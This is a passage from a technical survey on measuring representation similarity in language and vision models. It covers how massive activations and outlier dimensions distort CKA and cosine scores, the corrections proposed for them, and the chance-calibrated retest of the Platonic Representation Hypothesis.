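Timkey and van Schijndel checked for both effects using 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They compared four transformers with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word the same vector in every context. They also deleted the three coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed every cosine, and computed the squared correlation ($r^2$ below) between the old and new values.

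| Model and layer | Random-pair cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.95 |

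Deleting even a constant coordinate lowers $r^2$, because the full cosine also depends on the lengths of the two vectors, which vary. If the variation is normally distributed and the deleted coordinates are constant, $r^2$ is about $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the average cosine, so it can't fall below one half. The values for all four transformers are well below that, so their extreme coordinates must vary a good deal between tokens, and this variation largely determines which pairs look similar.

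Some of the variation depends on a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens in other positions. The extreme coordinates also often took unusual values at full stops.

### Extreme values at most tokens or at a few

Later work separated two phenomena. An outlier dimension is a coordinate with extreme values at most tokens. A massive activation is an enormous value at particular coordinates of a few particular tokens. (In this term, "activation" means a single number, not a token's whole vector.)

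*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622, and the median magnitude was 0.2. Short inputs produced about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four were massive. The massive values were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appeared at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

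Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They also barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed these few numbers in layer 2 and let the rest of the model run normally. Setting them to zero made perplexity, a measure of prediction error, infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The model therefore depends on these numbers, but they can be the same for every text.

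Timkey and van Schijndel found that predictions hardly changed when they zeroed the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet. This seemed to show the opposite, but their intervention was much milder than removing the extreme value from the residual stream in layer 2. They intervened only in the last four layers, where they set the normalisation step's scale and bias for those coordinates to zero. The extreme values still contributed to the vector's length, by which the normalisation divides every other coordinate.

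The most detailed study of outlier dimensions is Macocco, Graichen and colleagues' *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025). They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and examined the last layer at the end of each passage. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the largest 1 per cent of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand. Most were not outliers in earlier layers.

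Setting the outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen-14B and from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12B. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B were exceptions, losing less than half a point when their outlier dimensions were zeroed.

Sun, Chen and colleagues used an older definition of outlier dimensions, which requires magnitudes above 6 at a sizable share of tokens and layers. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Outlier dimensions and massive activations are less clearly separated in Gemma-2-2B. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) report in *Embracing Anisotropy* that its coordinate 334 averages 2,048 across layers at the marker that opens a text and 324 at the next word, "The". It is also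 above 100 at many later words in a biology question, such as "biology" and "respiration".

Roh and colleagues interpret such coordinates as detectors of subject matter. In biology questions, 84 per cent of the 100 tokens with the highest values in coordinate 334 were biological terms, and in mathematics questions 53 per cent were mathematical terms. Coordinate 1046 responded to numbers and operators, and coordinate 2106 to terms such as "ATP". They also tried adapting the model to a subject by adding a correction to its activations. Correcting only the coordinates with the largest average values worked better than correcting all of them in 34 of 57 subjects. This is weak support for their interpretation, since a result at least that good would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The examples of individual coordinates are more persuasive, although coordinate 2106 peaked at about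 44 in the biology question, too low to count as massive by Sun, Chen and colleagues' definition.

### Why models develop them

In five of the eight models, Macocco and colleagues traced the last layer's outlier dimensions to a simple heuristic of predicting common words. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's row in the unembedding matrix. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed all but Pythia-12B's 36 outlier dimensions, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and produced only 195 different tokens. Removing only the outlier dimensions increased the number of different predicted tokens from 7,504 to 11,116.

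The outlier dimensions push predictions towards common words by an almost constant amount. In passages where Pythia predicted "States", correctly or not, they added about as much to the score of "the" as in passages where it predicted "the", but the remaining 5,084 coordinates added more to the score of "States". Consistent with this, many of the outlier dimensions coincide with unusually large fixed weights and biases in the final normalisation and the last feed-forward block.

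The heuristic doesn't appear in every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancelled out. In StableLM-12B, removing these dimensions cut accuracy by 19 points but made the predictions less varied, so they must have a different function in that model.

Massive activations have more to do with attention. In most transformers, many attention heads give a large share of their attention to one or two tokens regardless of what those tokens mean. These tokens, called attention sinks, are usually the ones that carry massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attending to them adds nearly the same vector to all the other tokens, so they substitute for a bias term. When the researchers gave a small GPT-2 an explicit bias of this kind in each attention head, it trained equally well and developed no massive activations.

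Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward parts act as amplifiers. If $h$ is a token's normalised activation, the output at an affected coordinate $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large and $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. A token that lines up with $s$ therefore sets off all of these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the values persist until a late layer adds nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B the feed-forward parts of layers 2 and 31 do this, which fits the range that Sun, Chen and colleagues observed.

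The first token lines up with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. For that token, attention reduces to the same linear map in every text, and training has shaped this map so that its output points towards $s$. In the seven models tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Delimiters behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

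Normalisation turns massive activations into attention sinks. It divides the vector by its length, so the few huge coordinates stay large and the rest shrink to nearly zero. The next layer therefore receives nearly identical vectors for all the affected tokens, and attention heads can learn to use them as a fixed target.

This mechanism suggests that massive activations cause the sinks, although sinks can also form without them. The timing is consistent with a causal role. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the largest jump in magnitude comes two layers before the largest jump in attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. To test which design choices matter, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one choice at a time. Their standard model had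 a largest value of 3,818 and a sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, of 46.0 per cent. Adding a second normalisation after each block cut the largest value to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7 per cent. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest value to 153, while the sink ratio rose to 61.0 per cent. Neither change worsened perplexity. In another experiment, described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the gradient through the attention values suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

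A trained model can depend on massive activations even though a model trained differently would perform as well without them. Their size varies greatly with how the model is trained. Switching off weight decay raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275, and computing the loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens raised it to about 40,000. Two models of similar ability can therefore differ greatly in how much these values distort a comparison.

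None of this explains why the extreme values fall on individual coordinates. If the coordinate system were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size in each. Elhage and colleagues measured the departure from this using kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. In the run that inserted one fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the stream but stayed high in the coordinates the layers used. This fitted their suspicion that Adam was the cause, since Adam rescales updates in those coordinates. A more direct test with a 12-million-parameter model supports the explanation. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with plain gradient descent plus momentum, although training without Adam needed about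 16 times as many steps. The model was small, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The Adam optimizer explains why extreme directions align with coordinate axes, but not why large values are useful. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so an extreme direction distorts it equally whether or not that direction lies along a coordinate axis. The alignment does matter for corrections that treat each coordinate separately.

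### How one input can decide a similarity score

Take $n$ inputs and two models, and suppose that each model has a massive activation at exactly one input. Let $a$ be a list with 1 at the first model's affected input and 0 everywhere else, and let $b$ be the same for the second model. As the massive values grow, they swamp everything else, and the centred matrix $X$ approaches a multiple of the centred list $a$ along a single direction. Linear CKA then depends only on the two lists:

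$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) \to \mathrm{corr}(a,b)^2.$$

If the massive activations are at the same input, the lists are identical and CKA tends to 1, however unrelated the models' other activations are. If they are at different inputs, each centred list has squared length $(n-1)/n$ and their inner product is $-1/n$. The correlation is $-1/(n-1)$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) \to \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}.$$

For 1,000 inputs, this is about one in a million. If only one model has a massive activation, CKA is also small, typically about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}/n$, where PR is the other model's participation ratio.

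Centring does little to reduce massive activations, because they occur at very few inputs and centring subtracts only the mean over all inputs. A value $t$ at one of $n$ inputs raises the mean by only $t/n$, so the affected row keeps $t(n-1)/n$ after centring, or 99.9 per cent of the value for 1,000 inputs.

Massive activations in real models are large enough for these limits to matter. The squares of the two massive values at LLaMA2-7B's first token sum to about 8.8 million. Ordinary values have a median magnitude of 0.2, and only about one in a hundred exceeds 1.1, so the squared length of an ordinary activation is probably a few hundred. In a sample of 1,000 tokens that includes one first token, that token would account for about 95 per cent of the total squared length after centring. If two models both had this pattern at the same token, their CKA would be above 0.99 even if their activations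 at the other 999 tokens were unrelated.

The formula also holds when several inputs are affected. For example, in a sample of 3,000 tokens from 100 texts, one model might have massive activations at the 100 first tokens, and the other might have equally large ones at the first tokens and at one full stop in each text. LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA2-7B, respectively, behave roughly like this. CKA would be about 0.48. A reader would probably take this for moderate similarity, though it does not measure how either model represents the other 2,800 tokens.

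*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites similar results by Davari and colleagues, who found that shifting a subset of the inputs can change CKA almost arbitrarily without changing what a network does. The debiased estimator discards each input's inner product with itself, which removes the enormous term when only one input is affected. When two or more inputs are affected, their inner products with each other are also enormous and are not discarded, so the estimator doesn't solve the problem for data that includes the first token of each text.

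Procrustes distance has the same weakness as CKA. It tends to 0 if the same input is affected in both models and nearly to its maximum if different inputs are. RSA is much less sensitive to a single input, since each input takes part in only $2/n$ of the pairs and ranking limits the effect of each pair. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is also largely unaffected, because an input far from all the others is seldom among their nearest neighbours.

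Outlier dimensions are harder to avoid because they affect most inputs, and any that vary strongly get a large weight in CKA. In the last layer, many outlier dimensions track how common the predicted word is. Two models could score high there partly because both predict a common word after the same texts, even if their other coordinates differ. A difference in weighting alone can also produce a low score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features, which adds no information but gives them more weight, can reduce CKA to zero.

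### Comparing the remedies

The simplest correction is to leave the affected tokens out of the comparison. The others keep every token but limit the influence of extreme values. Standardising gives each coordinate mean 0 and variance 1, unit-length scaling divides each activation by its length, and ranking replaces each value in an activation with its rank from smallest to largest. The second column below gives the estimated share of the total variation that one massive activation would account for among 1,000 LLaMA2-7B tokens.

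| Remedy | Share held by one massive activation | Effect on outlier dimensions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 95% | None | |
| Excluding the tokens | 0 | None | Affected tokens differ between models |
| Standardising | About 0.05% | Gives them the same variance as other coordinates | Discards real differences in spread |
| Unit-length scaling | Usually under 1% | Almost none | Affected tokens still form a cluster |
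| Ranking | About 0.1% | Holds them near the top or bottom rank | Discards magnitudes |

The cleanest way to handle massive activations is to exclude the tokens that have them, provided the researcher drops the same rows from both models. The tokens must stay in the input text, because if the researcher deletes the first token, the next one becomes first and almost certainly develops massive activations of its own. A fixed rule such as skipping the first token misses the delimiters that have massive activations in some models, so it is safer to drop any token whose activation norm is, say, ten times the median in either model.

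Standardising limits massive activations because they inflate the standard deviation they are divided by. If only one input is affected, its standardised value is $\sqrt{n-1}$ whatever its original size. With 1,000 inputs, a value of 2,000 and a value of 40,000 both become about 32. This division also shrinks the ordinary tokens' values in that coordinate almost to zero, so any information there is lost. Standardising relies on extreme directions coinciding with coordinates, which holds reasonably well for models trained with Adam. It also removes differences in spread between coordinates, which Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score to keep.

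Scaling activations to unit length has the advantage of producing vectors similar to what the next layer receives, since normalisation does nearly the same thing. But it divides all of an activation's coordinates by the same number, so a coordinate that dominates at every token still dominates afterwards. When the data contain many first tokens, their scaled activations also form a cluster of nearly identical vectors, and two models can appear similar because both have this cluster, even if their activations have little else in common.

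Timkey and van Schijndel provide the best direct comparison of corrections, though only for similarity within one model. They checked how well cosines between word vectors matched human ratings of word similarity on four datasets with 4,577 word pairs. Standardising was the most reliable correction and improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, but often by less. Subtracting the mean was enough for most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme coordinates have very high variance as well as a large mean.

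They also tried subtracting the mean and removing the seven directions of greatest variance. This generally worked, but the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still scored poorly, and the result depended strongly on how many directions they removed. After standardising, the final layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The final layers therefore retain information about word meaning that earlier studies had concluded was lost, but a few coordinates had obscured it.

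## Correcting similarity scores for chance: the retest of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Two models with nothing in common can still get a high similarity score, even if neither has any extreme values. For the four invented words at the start, CKA averaged 0.47 over all ways of shuffling one model's rows. This null baseline depends on the measure, the number of inputs and the shape of the activations. The baseline became a prominent issue because of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is based on similarity scores that rise as models improve.

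### The hypothesis and its evidence

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that capable networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Its name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks converge because fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

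They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of discrete events, in which a picture and a caption are two lossless recordings of the same event. Suppose a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the inner products of its activations become

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

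where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. A lossless recording preserves these probabilities, so an image model and a text model would arrive at the same inner products, up to a constant, and hence at the same distances between all events. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions are not lossless.

The evidence from Huh and colleagues concerns only nearest neighbours. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=10$. Models that solved more of 19 image classification tasks shared more neighbours with each other. They then compared language models on captions with vision models on the matching pictures, using 1,024 pairs from WIT, a dataset of captioned Wikipedia images. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision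 models. The relationship was roughly linear, but the overlap reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so there is some agreement, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reported only a very weak trend with CKA. It also reported results with CKNNA, which restricts CKA to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models, and the trend became clearer with fewer neighbours. The idealised argument predicts agreement about all distances, so the evidence was narrower than the theory from the beginning.

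### How high CKA is by chance

Suppose that two models' activations are independent, centred and normally distributed. Let $s$ and $t$ be their mean squared lengths, and let $P$ and $Q$ be their participation ratios, the effective numbers of dimensions. CKA compares the matrices of inner products $K$ and $L$. The diagonal entries of $K$ are the squared lengths of the activations, all roughly $s$. The other entries average about zero, and the mean of their squares is $s^2/P$. The three sums in the CKA formula are therefore

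$$\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij} \approx nst, \qquad \sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2 \approx ns^2\Big(1+\frac nP\Big), \qquad \sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2 \approx nt^2\Big(1+\frac nQ\Big).$$

Only the diagonal contributes to the first sum, because the products of unrelated off-diagonal entries cancel out. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/P)(1+n/Q)}}.$$

The chance value thus comes entirely from each input's inner product with itself, which is positive in any model and does not measure how inputs relate to one another.

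If the activations are isotropic and both models have width $d$, then $P=Q=d$ and the formula reduces to $d/(d+n)$. Two unrelated models of width 4,096 would score 0.80 on 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues identify this dependence on width relative to sample size as the first of two distortions in model comparisons.

Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance value, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width. In any model, two random sets of $k$ inputs share $k^2/(n-1)$ members on average.

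| Measure | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, 4,096 effective dimensions | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| CKA, 768 effective dimensions | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| CKA, 50 effective dimensions | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Anisotropy lowers the chance value of CKA, often by a lot. A language model with 4,096 coordinates may have only 50 effective dimensions, and two such models would score 0.05 by chance on 1,024 inputs. Standardising every coordinate to correct for outlier dimensions usually spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the participation ratio and therefore the chance value. Correcting for chance is therefore more important after standardising.

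The assumption of normal distributions is unnecessary if chance means a random pairing of the inputs. Averaged over all shufflings, CKA is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat P\hat Q}}{n-1},$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the participation ratios of the two samples. For the four words these are 1.47 and 1.35, which gives the 0.47 above. The formula also makes it possible to find the null baseline of a published CKA score without rerunning the experiment, provided the paper reports participation ratios.

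Width inflates the score of related models too. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two isotropic models that share part of their signal, CKA on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the width grows, however little they share. In their example, if $r$ is the CKA that unlimited inputs would give and $c=d/(d+n)$ is the chance value, the measured score is approximately

$$c + (1-c)\,r.$$

With $c=0.80$, a true similarity of 0.25 appears as 0.85. Scores run only from 0.80 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, so small differences between them can reflect large differences in true similarity.

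### Taking the best of many layer pairs

The second distortion comes from taking the highest score across all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 layer pairs, while a 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real difference is smaller, but having more pairs still raises the highest chance score. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the maximum CKA rose as the number of layers per model increased from 2 to 128.

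With CKA, a search over layers can also go wrong because layers differ in their participation ratios and therefore in their chance values. With 1,024 inputs, random variation at one layer pair is usually tiny compared with these differences, so the search tends to select layers with high chance values, whether or not they resemble anything in the other model.

### Shuffling and debiasing

Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions with a procedure that works for any measure with a known maximum:

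1. Compute the statistic that the paper will report, $s_{\text{obs}}$. If this is the maximum over layer pairs, compute the maximum.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's activation matrices, using the same shuffle at every layer, and recompute the whole statistic, including the search over layers. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool the observed score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
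4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big).$$

In the example of a measured CKA of 0.85 and a chance value of 0.80, the rescaled score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, which is the true similarity. The shuffled scores also give a p-value, which is the share of scores in the pooled set that are at least as high as the observed one.

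The second step has to include the search over layers. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, unrelated models with more layers still scored higher. The procedure also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but tokens from the same text are not, because they share a topic and often much of their context. With token-level data, the researcher should shuffle in a way that preserves this grouping, for example by moving whole texts, because otherwise the threshold may be too low.

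For CKA there is also an analytic correction. The chance value comes from the diagonal, so debiased CKA sets the diagonals of both matrices to zero, giving $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$, and adjusts the centring to compensate. With $\mathbf 1$ as a column of ones, it computes

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\operatorname{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right)$$

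and reports

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}.$$

This score averages exactly zero over all shufflings, and it can be slightly negative. Its standard deviation over shufflings is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$ for $n$ inputs, regardless of the models' widths. This is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs but 0.71 for four. On the four words, debiased CKA is 1.00, higher than the ordinary score of 0.80. Debiasing removes a systematic error but not the noise, and with four inputs the score is almost all noise.

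In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, debiased CKA and calibrated CKA agreed closely. Debiased CKA takes less computation because it needs no shuffling, but it doesn't correct for choosing the best layer pair, and the debiasing method exists only for CKA.

### The retest

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models on the same 1,024 captioned images. They paired each of 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For each similarity measure, they took the highest score over layer pairs and correlated it with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration.

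| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models that agree on all distances must also agree on nearest neighbours. They found a similar pattern when they compared language models with video models.

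Calibration weakened the evidence that global similarity between vision and language models grows with capability, but it did not show that the similarity itself is an illusion, since all 204 pairs remained significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. The correlation of 0.45 is compatible with either a moderate trend or none, because only 12 language models supply the variation in capability. The correlation also depends on the choice of vision models. For the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2, a family of vision models trained without labels, it was 0.92 before calibration and 0.31 after.

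The retest also differs from the original study, where the CKA trend was very weak. Both descriptions may be right, because a correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not how much they rise. Either way, the retest mostly undermines a trend that Huh and colleagues did not rely on.

The survival of the neighbour trend is not very surprising, because the chance value is 0.01 for every pair, and subtracting nearly the same threshold from every score can't change a correlation much. The retest therefore confirms that width and depth did not cause the trend, but it does not rule out other possible causes, such as the choice of captions.

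Gröger and colleagues also claim that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. They base this on CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each inner product with a similarity that falls off with distance. With the narrowest kernel, raw scores were close to 1, but for many pairs the calibrated scores were not above chance. This is weak evidence for the claim, because raw scores that high suggest that the kernel was so narrow that each input resembled only itself, which would leave no distances to compare. With the next wider kernel, they did find agreement above chance.

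### Is global convergence ruled out?

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration itself can remove a real CKA trend, because the best-matching layer pair may not be the pair with the highest chance value. In an invented example, a small model's best layer pair scores 0.50, and no pair has a chance value above 0.10. The model's calibrated score is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. A larger model's best pair scores 0.60, also with a chance value of 0.10, but another of its layers has more effective dimensions and a chance value of 0.50. The threshold for the maximum is then about 0.50, and the calibrated score falls to 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. If each best pair were measured against its own chance value, the score would have risen from 0.44 to 0.56.

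Something like this happened with the first LLaMA models, where Shi and colleagues found that calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. They could predict the drop from properties of single models. When they fixed the layers in advance at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This is a convincing objection to the result for ordinary CKA. It makes the calibrated maximum a poor measure of how much similarity there is, though it doesn't invalidate Gröger and colleagues' procedure as a test of whether any similarity exists.

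The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Its null baseline is zero at every layer, so differences in effective dimensions can't raise the threshold in the same way. The null scores have a standard deviation of 0.0014, so the highest of a thousand layer pairs would probably stay below 0.02 by chance. Subtracting so little should not turn a correlation of 0.65 into −0.01 unless the models' scores were nearly the same to begin with. It would help to see debiased CKA at fixed layers for all 204 pairs.

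*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (2026) also challenges the local-only view. It compares minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Agreement between these trees survived calibration and generally grew with model capacity, which the paper interprets as global convergence. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared, so most of this evidence repeats the neighbour result. The other shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but had no established trend with model size.

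### How far the neighbour result extends

The trend linking language performance to neighbour overlap weakened in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) as the set of captioned images grew from 1,024 towards a million. Overlap with a fixed $k$ also fell. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs but only the closest thousandth of 1 per cent of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Shi and colleagues show that this accounts for at least part of the fall, and overlap stays nearly stable when $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Vision and language models seem to agree on fairly broad neighbourhoods.

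Caption quality also matters. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models, including newer families for which earlier work had found no clear trend. They measured each model's overlap with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, and correlated it with the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, 0.26 on short synthetic captions, and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so informative content seems to matter more than length. Overlap also rose with accuracy on science questions, but not significantly with accuracy on mathematics problems.

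None of these scores could show that models converge because they capture the same reality, which is the more ambitious part of the Platonic hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar organisation doesn't by itself show what the activations represent.

### Linear structure as an explanation

Why would models agree on neighbours but not on the rest of the geometry? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that an activation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input:

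$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big) + \eta(x).$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every model. The weights $m(x)$ give the importance of each attribute, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the columns of $A$ are the attributes' directions, and $\eta(x)$ is noise. The weights, directions and noise differ between models.

If each input has few attributes and the attributes' directions are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of two activations is mostly a sum over the attributes the inputs share. A photograph of a dog on a beach and one of a dog in the sea share several attributes, so their activations are close together in any model that meets these conditions. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the noise and the overlap between directions are small, a large inner product implies many shared attributes, and enough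 shared attributes imply a large inner product. If two inputs share no attributes, their inner product comes only from noise and small overlaps between directions, which vary from model to model. CKA includes all such pairs, but they have little effect on neighbour overlap.

Their experiments fit this account. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, and found that the features were typically more similar across models than the original activations. Subtracting the mean and scaling to unit length also consistently increased similarity. Language models and text embedding models, which turn whole texts into single vectors, represented common words more similarly than rare ones. The decline in similarity was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which would be expected if rare words had noisier activations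 because the models were trained on fewer examples of them.

However, ordinary compression can apparently also remove what is specific to one model, so the gain from sparse features is not specific evidence for shared attributes. Herbst and colleagues found that keeping only the highest-variance directions, which together explained 40 per cent of the variance, preserved or slightly improved the overlap between vision and language models. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement. The word-frequency result is more distinctive, because it follows from treating part of each activation as estimation noise.

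Bangachev and colleagues also question whether chance explains the width effect. They argue that real activations are highly structured, so calculations with independent random numbers may not apply to them. Wider models also have room for more attribute directions that are nearly orthogonal, which could make the models genuinely more similar. This is a reasonable warning against attributing every increase with width to chance, but it does not affect the correction, because shuffling preserves the structure within each model and breaks only the pairing between models. Gröger and colleagues tested vision models that differed mainly in width and found that the threshold for CKA rose with the combined width of the pair, with a correlation of 0.88.

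### Pairs of language models

The retest contains no comparison between two language models, so its negative result for CKA doesn't apply to such pairs. Two language models can be given the same text, and they often have similar training data and designs, so their activations could share much more of their geometry than those of a language model and a vision model do. Whether that similarity grows with scale across model families is a separate question.

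The neighbour scores do differ greatly. On the Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues measured an overlap of about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and the text embedding model NV-Embed-v2 across many pairs of early and middle layers. The best overlap between Qwen3-8B and DINOv3 was 0.143. Chance is 0.01 in both cases, so correcting for it barely changes either score. This is only one pair of language models, but the difference is too large for width or depth to explain.

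CKA scores between language models need more checking because the score expected by chance depends on the number of inputs and the models' effective dimensions. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models with 768 effective dimensions would score 0.43, but that score is about nine times the chance value for models with 50. Brown and colleagues used debiased CKA for their Pythia comparisons, so width did not inflate those scores. To interpret an ordinary CKA score, a reader needs the number of inputs and the participation ratios after all preprocessing. If the score is a maximum over layers, the reader also needs to know which layers produced it and the chance value for those layers.

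## Low similarity between four model families at one to three billion parameters

Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated activations regardless of the models' widths, so it is a sensible measure for language models of different sizes. In 2026, an author four weeks into interpretability research used it to compare six small models from four families. The author did this first project alone on a single graphics card and posted it online. Similarity was about 0.2 between models from different families and 0.91 between two Llama models, a spread that covers most of the published range.

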